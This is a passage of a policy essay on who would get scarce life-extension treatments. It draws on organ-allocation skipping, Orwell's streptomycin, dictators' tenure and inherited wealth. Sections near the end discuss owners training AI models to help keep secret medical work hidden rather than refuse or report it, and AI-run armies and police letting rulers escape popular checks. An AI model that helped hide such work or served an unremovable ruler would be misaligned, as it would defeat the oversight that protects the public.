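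The study is strong evidence against the claim that poor organ quality explains most of the skipping. In *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, OPTN argues that the share of organs going unused rose along with skipping. That is weaker evidence, because the organisations were also collecting more organs from older and sicker donors, more of which would have gone unused anyway. Neither source shows that rich patients bribed anyone. Privately insured patients probably gained because the favoured hospitals had more of them, or because they tend to be healthier and so are easier to call in at short notice.

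Reform began in August 2024, when HRSA asked the network to explain the practice. In July 2025 the network got a board independent of its main contractor, and it paused work on other allocation rules to deal with the practice, according to HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025). The health department then published a dashboard of skipped patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that 15.2 per cent of allocations in June 2025 skipped patients. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) adds that officials now prepare compliance reports on all 55 organisations and accept anonymous complaints. In January 2026 they were still reviewing a draft definition of an "offer".

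Regulators have also begun to remove licences. They acted against a Miami organisation in September 2025 and moved against another, which serves Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states, in August 2026 (Mukherjee, 2026, *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*). Officials cited unsafe practices, errors and poor performance in Miami, and patient safety in the second case. Regional organisations now know that they can lose their licences, but neither case shows that they might lose them for skipping patients. Tougher oversight may also discourage donation, since Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) links a fall in donations to the publicity.

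### How George Orwell got streptomycin

Orwell entered a Scottish hospital with tuberculosis in December 1947, when Britain could afford only 50 kilograms of American streptomycin. The health minister, Aneurin Bevan, had told Parliament that June that the government's supplies were only for clinical trials (Hansard, 1947). Orwell was too old for the main trial, and his hospital was not part of it.

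The James Lind Library's *Down and almost out in Scotland* describes how Orwell got the drug anyway. His specialist suggested asking David Astor, a friend with American connections, to buy it. Astor also contacted Bevan, who had once been Orwell's editor, to make sure there would be no trouble over the import licence. The dollars for the purchase came from American sales of *Animal Farm*, and the drug arrived within weeks. Orwell later wrote that a patient could get it only by "some kind of wire-pulling".

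The drug cost £1 a gram plus 60 per cent tax, so Orwell's 50 days at a gram a day cost about £80, roughly three months' pay for a manual worker. Money was only part of his advantage, because a prosperous shopkeeper could have found £80 but not the dollars or a friend who could write to the minister. There is no record that Bevan broke a rule for him, and Orwell's private purchase took nothing from the government's 50 kilograms. But his own account is good evidence that influence mattered.

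Orwell had a severe allergic reaction and had to stop taking the drug. He gave the rest to the hospital, which used it to treat two doctors' wives, and both recovered. Other patients in Scotland needed it just as badly, but the doctors' families were nearby.

By 1949 British factories were making streptomycin. In April 1950 an MP asked Bevan why customs officers were stopping private imports of the drug. According to Hansard (1950), Bevan answered that British supplies were adequate and offered to take immediate action for any patient who could not get it. He could now apply the import rule strictly because few people had reason to evade it.

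### When rules have held

These cases suggest five conditions that help officials enforce an allocation rule. The first is that few people control the supply. In 1943 nearly every American civilian who wanted penicillin had to satisfy Chester Keefer's committee. But this also makes it easier for patients to know whom to approach. Banting controlled the insulin in Toronto, and Elizabeth Hughes's family needed to persuade only him.

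The rules are also easier to enforce if the treatment needs a hospital and a team. Several people at St. Vincent had to take part in the deception or ignore it, whereas one doctor could give Orwell his injections.

The third condition is that other people can see who gets treated. Reporters found out about Jobs's transplant within months, despite the hospital's denial. The network keeps a ranked list for every organ, and Edsall-Parr's mother learned the full story only because reporters examined such records.

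Gatekeepers must also face a credible threat of losing something, such as a licence, if they break the rules. A committee that closes 99.5 per cent of its cases without action does not pose that threat.

The last condition gets less attention than it should. Powerful people seldom need a rationed treatment. About 100,000 of 264 million American adults are waiting for an organ, or one in 2,640. The Swiss bank UBS counts 3,302 billionaires in the world (Gioino, 2026, *‘Some of today's billionaires seemingly want to live forever’*). At the American rate, one or two of them would be waiting for an organ, or perhaps a few more because billionaires are older than average. The transplant rules have therefore rarely had to withstand pressure from such people. Rules for rationing life extension could face pressure from all of them, because they are all ageing.

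### Three forms of life extension

| Condition | Cheap pill | Personalised therapy | Treatment its developer keeps secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply passes through few hands | Only until other makers copy it | Yes, a few specialised laboratories | Yes, but they are the owner's |
| Needs a hospital and a team | No | Yes | Perhaps a small private clinic |
| Others can see who is treated | Hardly | Yes, if laboratories must report each batch | No |
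| Gatekeepers can lose a licence | Doctors and pharmacists can, but not illegal online sellers | Yes, except in countries with weak rules | Doctors can, if anyone finds out |
| Powerful people rarely need it | No | No | No |

Officials could not stop rich people from getting a cheap pill early, but this would matter only until factories could make enough for everyone. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for unapproved uses, so some healthy people already take rapamycin in the hope of living longer.

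The personalised therapy is most like an organ transplant. Each batch would carry one patient's name, so inspectors could compare a laboratory's output with the official list. The easiest way to evade the rules would be to go to another country. Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, has already attracted a company that sells an unproven gene therapy for about $25,000 to people who hope to live longer. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics sell some drugs that have completed only the first phase of human trials. Countries could bar insurers from paying for treatment abroad, as Israel did, but people rich enough to jump this queue wouldn't need insurance.

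A developer who wanted to keep a treatment secret would have trouble finding out whether it worked. As in the trial described earlier, showing that a drug halves the risk of death at 70 might take five years and 3,000 volunteers, too many people to keep a secret. Most companies would also make far more money by selling a treatment to millions than by hiding it. Secrecy is therefore more likely if the owner doesn't need the money, or if the treatment rejuvenates people so visibly that nobody needs a large trial.

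Secret use would also be hard for outsiders to detect. Suppose that 50 people aged 70 secretly took a drug that halved their risk of death. The usual risk at that age is 2 per cent a year, and it doubles every eight years. About six of them would die within five years if the drug did nothing, and about three if it worked. But even if the drug did nothing, there would be three or fewer deaths about one time in six. Even a journalist who knew all the names could not be sure from the deaths that anything unusual was going on.

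### Patients who own the laboratory

The first people to use a gerotherapy may own the company that makes it, whereas the kidney patients in Seattle had no control over the dialysis machines. Gioino reports that UBS identifies 440 "moonshot billionaires", who put large sums into risky technologies and together hold $5.6 trillion, or 28.4 per cent of all billionaires' wealth. The category includes backers of AI, clean energy and robots, so it does not show how many fund longevity research or how much they spend on it. But some individual investments are large, such as the $180 million Sam Altman put into Retro Biosciences. The economist Joel Mokyr, quoted in the UBS report, thinks such research is easy to fund because some billionaires "seemingly want to live forever".

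A company's owner can decide where it runs its trials and who gets any leftover doses. The owner could also volunteer for a trial, which would look generous and might be brave. If the trial is placebo-controlled, the investigators should at least assign the owner at random like everyone else.

Heads of state have shown interest in life extension too. On 3 September 2025, before a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up a conversation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72. Putin said that doctors could keep transplanting organs until people achieved immortality, and Xi replied that people might live to 150 this century. The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025) adds that Putin later told reporters that modern medicine gave reason to hope for much longer lives.

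Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that replacing one organ after another is unlikely to stop ageing, because ageing affects the whole body. The exchange, which lasted less than a minute, shows that two leaders with great power over their countries' hospitals and regulators have thought about living much longer. It doesn't show that either man has access to special treatment. But a doctor who refused to treat such a leader ahead of other patients would have more to fear than one who agreed.

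### How AI could reduce the number of people who know

Rich people have always had private doctors, but until now they have needed many other people to discover and make a new drug. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that someone who runs many AI agents at once is more like the head of a workforce than the user of a better tool. Their paper is not about secret medicines, but if agents could design a therapy, plan the experiments and analyse the results, the agents' owner might need ten human employees where a drug company would need hundreds.

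This would make a secret much easier to keep. If each of n people who know has a chance p of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, the chance that it survives for t years is:

(1 − p)^(nt)

Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret in any given year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of keeping it for five years is then less than one in a million with 300 people, but about 60 per cent with ten. A smaller team also has fewer people who might refuse to take part. An AI developer might train its models to refuse such work or report it, but an owner who controlled the model could train it to cooperate.

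People still have to run most laboratories, look after the animals, make sterile doses and inject patients. The danger will grow as machines take over more of these jobs.

AI could also help rich patients get around public rules. Sharp and colleagues expect that affluent people could use better AI agents to navigate complicated bureaucracies and get better health care. An agent could register a patient at every hospital that would accept them and watch for openings all night. But they also suggest that governments could offer good agents to everyone. With one, Screws might have learned in her first year which hospitals accept the intestines that others refuse.

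### Remedies

Governments that pay for research can attach conditions to the money. Since 1980, American law has let the government license a publicly funded invention to someone else if the company that holds it does not make it reasonably available. No agency used this power in its first four decades, and in 2023 officials refused to use it against an expensive prostate cancer drug developed with public money. Clear terms in the original grant would work better than a power that officials are reluctant to use. The University of Toronto did something similar with insulin when it made manufacturers share their improvements. But grant conditions can't bind a laboratory that a billionaire has funded from the start.

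Compulsory licensing applies to privately funded inventions, and campaigners used the threat of it to help bring down the price of HIV drugs. It works well for pills, which other companies can copy from a patent and a sample, but less well for complicated biological products. In 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing methods. Afrigen, a South African company, had to work out its own process and produced its first small batches in early 2022. A licence for a personalised gerotherapy should therefore include the manufacturing instructions and training for the new maker's staff, and a government can issue one only if it knows the treatment exists.

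Disclosure rules could deal with part of that problem. Governments could require developers to report every use of an experimental gerotherapy on a person, including the developer's owner, and could pay whistleblowers, as American law already does when they expose fraud against the government. Patients would reasonably object to having their names published, so regulators could publish totals instead, although even totals can identify people in a small group. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* gives this as the reason for not publishing the real reports on individual organisations. An independent inspector who could see the names but not publish them would be a fair compromise, except under a dictator, where the inspector would work for the person being inspected.

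The most promising remedy is to agree on access before regulators approve the treatment, while the developer still needs something from the public. The drug company Gilead did this with lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. In October 2024, eight months before American approval, it licensed six manufacturers to make cheap versions for 120 poorer countries. Two of them have since agreed to charge about $40 a year from 2027, compared with an American list price of more than $28,000. The licensing agreement left out several middle-income countries, including Brazil, where volunteers had taken part in the trials.

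Governments could ask for similar terms before letting a gerotherapy company recruit volunteers, and make sure the terms cover the volunteers' own countries. The terms could set the share of early doses that goes to the public list, forbid private sales until supply reaches a stated level, and require the company to license other manufacturers if it falls behind. A company might threaten to run its trials elsewhere, but it would still want to sell in the United States and Europe. If governments there insisted on the same terms, most companies would probably accept them.

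All these rules would be easier to enforce if supply grew quickly. Dukeminier (1970), in *Supplying Organs for Transplantation*, warned that it would be hard to stop people from buying organs unless more became available. People still buy kidneys illegally, and no one can yet manufacture them. But manufacturers could probably make more of a gerotherapy, so the agreement should also commit the company to building factories before the therapy is approved, with public money if necessary.

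## What happens to political power if only the powerful live longer

If the Seattle committee chose badly when rationing dialysis, the people it turned away suffered most. Extending a dictator's life could harm millions of people who never applied for treatment, because they might have to live under the same ruler for another 50 years. That risk would remain even if manufacturers could make enough doses for everyone.

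Powerful people might do a good deal of harm with extra years of life, which weakens Davis's objection that banning life extension is levelling down. A ban that prevented such harm would make other people better off. Without one, rulers could stay in office for longer, fortunes could grow in the same hands for a century, and rich citizens could lose their fellow feeling for poor ones who die much younger.

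### Sandberg's model of rulers who do not age

In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Sandberg, who had used records of past political leaders to estimate how long rulers would stay in power if they did not age. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way to estimate how much a factor such as age raises or lowers the yearly risk of an event, in this case losing power. When he removed the effect of age, the rulers' average time in power rose by four years, from about 12.

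The gain is small because ageing seldom ends a dictator's rule. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as the dictator gets rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the other dangerous people around them. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, counted how leaders of 130 countries, including democracies, left power between 1945 and 2000. Only 65 of 1,184 departures were natural deaths, while opponents deposed 222 leaders.

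The economist Bryan Caplan had told the same podcast that if Stalin had made himself immortal, he would have an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia. Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before the interview, so Caplan's figure implies a risk of losing power of about 0.34 per cent a year. Sandberg's average of 16 years implies a risk of about 6 per cent a year, which would give Stalin less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting until 2018. But Stalin had already ruled for a quarter of a century and killed most of his rivals, so the average probably overstates his risk.

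### The rare ruler who might never lose power

An average gain of four years could mean four more years for every ruler, or 400 more years for one ruler in a hundred and nothing for the rest. People who worry about immortal dictators have the second case in mind. Sandberg's data can't show how common such rulers would be, because everyone in the records aged and died.

Data on long-serving dictators are less reassuring than his average. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Some were "personalist" rulers, who keep power in their own hands instead of sharing it with a strong party or a group of generals. Of the personalists who lasted at least 20 years, 40 per cent died in office. Among those aged 65 or over, the figure was 50 per cent, and the average time in power was 36 years.

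Suppose that after 20 years such a ruler has a constant yearly risk d of dying and an equal, independent risk r of removal by other people. The average time left in power is then:

with ageing: 1/(d + r) = 16 years

without deaths from ageing: 1/r = 32 years

By a rough calculation from a small group, about one in 23 of the rulers who did not age would last another hundred years. Sandberg's average is therefore only limited comfort, because it is pulled down by the many dictators who lose power before age matters much. Ageing mainly limits the ones who have already defeated their rivals.

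On the other hand, some rivals may put up with an old ruler because they expect to outlive him. If he stopped ageing, they would have nothing to wait for, and some might act sooner. Sandberg similarly said that would-be dictators might get fed up with waiting. The risk of a coup could therefore rise, but we can't estimate by how much from historical records.

### What follows a dictator's death

Postponing a ruler's death matters more if the death would have changed something. Jones and Olken tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth by comparing average growth in the five years before a leader's death with the five years after. They used only the 57 cases in which a leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Voters and plotters are more likely to remove a leader when the economy is doing badly,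 so including those removals would have made the comparison misleading.

Growth changed more around these deaths than chance would easily explain. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average leader with one better than about five in six others would raise annual growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points. They found the effect among the 29 autocrats, especially those who ruled without political parties or a legislature, but not among the 22 democratic leaders. That sample is small, so democratic leaders may have some effect too.

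Growth rose after some autocrats died and fell after others. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards, but the average improvement across all the autocrats was only 0.4 percentage points. Neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall after their death. This is some evidence against the common belief that autocrats govern worse the longer they stay in power, at least on the economy. A country whose autocrat lived for another century would get another century of that person's economic judgement, whether good or bad.

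Political change follows a dictator's death less often than many people hope. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* summarises Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012.

| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in place a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in place five years later | 76% | 32% |
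| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

When a regime did fall after a death, a new dictatorship usually replaced it. Only about three of the 79 deaths led to democracy within a year. Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for those with a strong party or army.

Comparing death in office with other exits understates how much a dictator's death matters. A dictator who dies in office usually still has the support of the people who run the country, whereas a regime that suffers a coup or revolt was already in trouble. For a decision about extending a dictator's life, the relevant comparison is between the dictator dying and staying in power. Some changes also take longer than a year. Spain held free elections in 1977, nineteen months after Franco died.

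A dictator's death can also reduce repression without bringing democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to increase towards the end of a long dictatorship and to ease in the five years after the leader goes. It eased most after personalist rulers who had lasted 20 years or more. After Stalin died, the Soviet Union remained a one-party state under Khrushchev, but people came home from the labour camps.

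Long rule may also make democracy less likely afterwards. Democracy followed 24 per cent of the time when a leader had ruled for at least 20 years, and 48 per cent of the time when the leader had ruled for less. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think this is partly because long-serving rulers weaken the institutions and opposition groups that a democracy would need. If they are right, a country might be less able to become democratic after a dictator's hundredth year in power than after the twentieth.

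### How AI could make rulers harder to remove

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce something to tax. Mass protests usually bring down a ruler only when the security forces refuse to protect him. Several writers argue that AI could remove this check on a ruler's power. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet seen a government that could do without most of its people.

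*AI-enabled coups* describes how autonomous weapons and robots could replace human soldiers and obey a single person. AI workers could also make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after them. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, warns that a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

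The comparison with oil states is weaker than *Position* suggests. *Position* includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but both governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services. But they did so partly to keep citizens content, and a ruler with an automated police force might not do the same.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure because they control people largely by threatening to punish them, and such threats don't deter an AI agent. An agent could break the law or undermine the regime, and the workers it replaced would be idle and resentful. But whoever trains an AI system can try to make it obedient without threats, and the ruler's safety would depend on how well that worked. The ruler would also need the engineers who maintained the system. A few dozen engineers are easier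 to watch and reward than thousands of officers, but each of them would be better placed to seize control.

If AI did protect rulers from other people, life extension would matter far more than Sandberg's model suggests. Suppose two rulers take power at 60 and face the same risk of removal every year. One ages and has the ordinary risk of death used in earlier examples, while the other doesn't age and has Bostrom's constant risk of death of 0.07 per cent a year.

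| Yearly risk of removal | Average years in power, ageing normally | Average years in power, never ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 20 |
| 1% | 21 | 93 |
| 0.1% | 23 | About 590 |

If a ruler faces a 5 per cent risk of removal each year, life extension adds only seven years to their expected time in power. Reducing that risk to 0.1 per cent adds only ten years if the ruler ages normally. A ruler with both life extension and the lower risk could expect to stay in power for centuries.

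80,000 Hours, the careers advice organisation that produced the Sandberg interview, calls the worst outcome "stable totalitarianism", a regime that dominates much of the world and lasts for thousands of years or forever. It notes that totalitarian regimes have so far fallen to outside enemies, internal resistance or succession problems. A very rough calculation put the chance of a stable one arising over about the next century at below 1 per cent. Its article points out that a dictator might not need a longer life, because an AI system that controlled the army and police could keep pursuing the dictator's goals after the dictator died. Denying dictators a gerotherapy would not prevent that.

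### A fortune that grows for a century

At 4 per cent growth a year after inflation, a fortune multiplies by:

1.04⁴⁰ ≈ 4.8 in 40 years

1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50 in 100 years

Wareham told Utrecht University that longer lives would let the rich compound their wealth, which they could use to promote their own causes and interests. A billionaire who left $1 billion to grow and lived on other income would have about $50 billion a century later. Wareham expects the very old to become much richer than the young.

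But money doesn't stop growing when its owner dies. If the billionaire left everything to one child, who left everything to one grandchild, the family would have the same $50 billion. And if the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, the fortune's share of it would rise about sevenfold over the century, which is still a lot but far less than fiftyfold.

Death matters because it often divides a fortune and lets the government tax it. Suppose the fortune passes to a new generation three times in the century. Each time the government takes 40 per cent, the top federal rate in the United States, and two children share the rest. There are then eight heirs, and each has:

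50 × 0.6³ ÷ 8 ≈ 1.4 times the original fortune

One long-lived owner would have $50 billion, while each great-grandchild would have about $1.4 billion. The real difference would usually be smaller, because rich families avoid much of the tax and some American states let them keep money in trusts indefinitely. A long-lived owner would also have more time to give the money away or lose it.

Even a trust that preserves all the money can't preserve the founder's control of it. John D. Rockefeller made his fortune in oil, but in 2014 a foundation set up by his grandsons announced that it would sell its fossil-fuel investments. If Rockefeller had still been alive, he might have spent the same money defending the oil industry. A single owner who lived long enough could pursue one political aim for a century, keep the same allies and never have to persuade a brother or sister. Some company founders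 also hold shares with extra votes that expire when the founder dies. If those founders stopped ageing, the other shareholders might wait a very long time to have much say.

### Blake on citizens with different lifespans

Blake bases his fear that long-lived rich people would see the poor as a different kind of creature on what the philosopher John Rawls called civic friendship. In a democracy, people must sometimes accept less than they have the power to take, because they think other citizens' interests matter. Blake thinks people have to practise this skill, for instance by voting and arguing about politics together. He thinks it also helps that their lives follow a similar course, and quotes Dickens, who described people at Christmas seeing one another as "fellow-passengers to the grave".

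A rich person of 50 who expected to live to 160 could train for a new career or start another family, while a poor person of the same age would be thinking about how to afford retirement. Blake compares this with earlier worries that wealthy parents would buy growth hormone to make their children taller.

His evidence comes from psychology. A 2009 study by Michael Kraus and colleagues found that richer people were less inclined to mention circumstances when explaining success and failure. In 2020, Mario Sainz and colleagues found that seeing poor people as more like animals increased blame for their poverty and reduced support for redistributing wealth. These findings support the last part of Blake's argument, that people who dehumanise the poor will do less for them. Neither study tested whether a difference in lifespan makes people dehumanise anyone.

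There is reason to doubt that a modest difference in lifespan would make rich and poor people strangers to each other. Women live several years longer than men in nearly every country, and this doesn't seem to have that effect. But men and women live in the same families, whereas rich and poor people often live in different neighbourhoods and send their children to different schools. The 80-year gap that Blake imagines is also far larger.

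Researchers could start testing Blake's prediction as soon as a gerotherapy went on sale, decades before anyone reached 160, because people would change their plans once they expected to live longer. If rich patients became less willing to pay for other people's schools and pensions than similar people still waiting for treatment, that would be early evidence that he was right.

### Limits on office and wealth

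One response is to let everyone have the treatment and limit what powerful people can do with the extra time. Equal access would remove the difference in lifespan that worries Blake. It would do little about dictators, who would also be treated, and it could widen the gap between old and young fortunes.

Sandberg proposes term limits, including for ordinary jobs, so that perhaps nobody could hold the same job for more than a century. He thinks life extension could cause more trouble in universities than in dictatorships, because a professor who never aged would keep getting better at academic intrigue. Some evidence supports this concern. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that after a leading life scientist died unexpectedly, researchers who had not worked with that person published about 8 per cent more in the field.

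Lifetime appointments to the US Supreme Court would work badly if justices lived very long lives. A justice appointed at 50 who lived to 145 could serve for 95 years. If all nine did, a seat would become vacant only about once every ten or eleven years, and many presidents would never appoint anyone. A fixed term of 18 years would produce a vacancy every two years, however long the justices lived.

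Presidential term limits work more often than one might expect. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to stay on, and about half of those failed, so roughly five in six did not get round the limit. Those who do are dangerous because they tend to stay. Of 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 stayed for at least another decade or died in office. A ruler can also comply with a limit by changing jobs and still keep power, as Vladimir Putin did when he became prime minister from 2008 to 2012 and remained the most powerful person in Russia. If people might live for centuries, it would make more sense to limit the total years a person can spend in high office of any kind.

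Inheritance tax would need a similar change, because owners might not die for centuries. Over 30 years, an annual tax of about 1.7 per cent would reduce a very large fortune by as much as a single 40 per cent tax at death. Owners would have to value their property every year and might move it abroad. Several European countries have abandoned wealth taxes because of these problems. Wareham suggests considering limits on campaign spending, and mentions his colleague Ingrid Robeyns's more radical proposal to limit how much anyone can own. Campaign limits would be easier to introduce, but they wouldn't stop a billionaire from buying a newspaper or a social network.

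None of these measures would restore a ruler's dependence on soldiers and workers if AI had removed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Governments would have to do this early, because a ruler who already controlled the best systems would have no reason to share them.

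### Delaying or denying treatment to powerful people

The other approach is to exclude powerful people or make them wait. If officials had to decide who was too dangerous to live longer, they would be judging social worth again, and rulers might use that power against their critics. A rule based on office would be fairer and easier to check. For example, presidents, ministers and senior judges could become eligible for the treatment only after they leave their posts.

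An eight-year wait would be much riskier for older leaders. Assuming the same risks of death as before, about 21 per cent of 70-year-olds would die during the wait, compared with about 3 per cent of 45-year-olds. The rule might therefore encourage parties to choose younger candidates and encourage older leaders to retire. It would do most good in posts that people can hold for life. For a president who must leave after eight years anyway, it would add a serious personal risk and do little to protect the public.

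Denying life extension to political leaders would be hardest to enforce in dictatorships, where it would be most needed. A doctor who refused to treat a dictator would be in danger, as would any official who ordered the refusal. A country whose courts could keep treatment from a president could probably also make that president obey a term limit. For most countries, then, limiting power is the better policy, because it can provide the same protection without letting anyone die.

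Foreign suppliers might be able to refuse a dictator treatment when people at home could not. If only a few laboratories could make the treatment and patients needed it every three months, the governments that regulated those laboratories could withhold it from rulers who cancelled elections. Those governments would also gain great influence over other countries' leaders, and might use it to demand military bases or cheap oil rather than elections. A threatened ruler could steal the method or take foreigners hostage and trade them for doses.

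Those governments could instead offer treatment as a reward for giving up power. A ruler of 75 who expected to die in office within about ten years might accept 60 healthy years in comfortable exile. But retired dictators have reason to fear their successors. Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency of Kazakhstan to a chosen successor in 2019 and kept control of its Security Council. Less than three years later, the successor forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies. A ruler who watched this happen might prefer to keep the presidency and pay for a laboratory at home.
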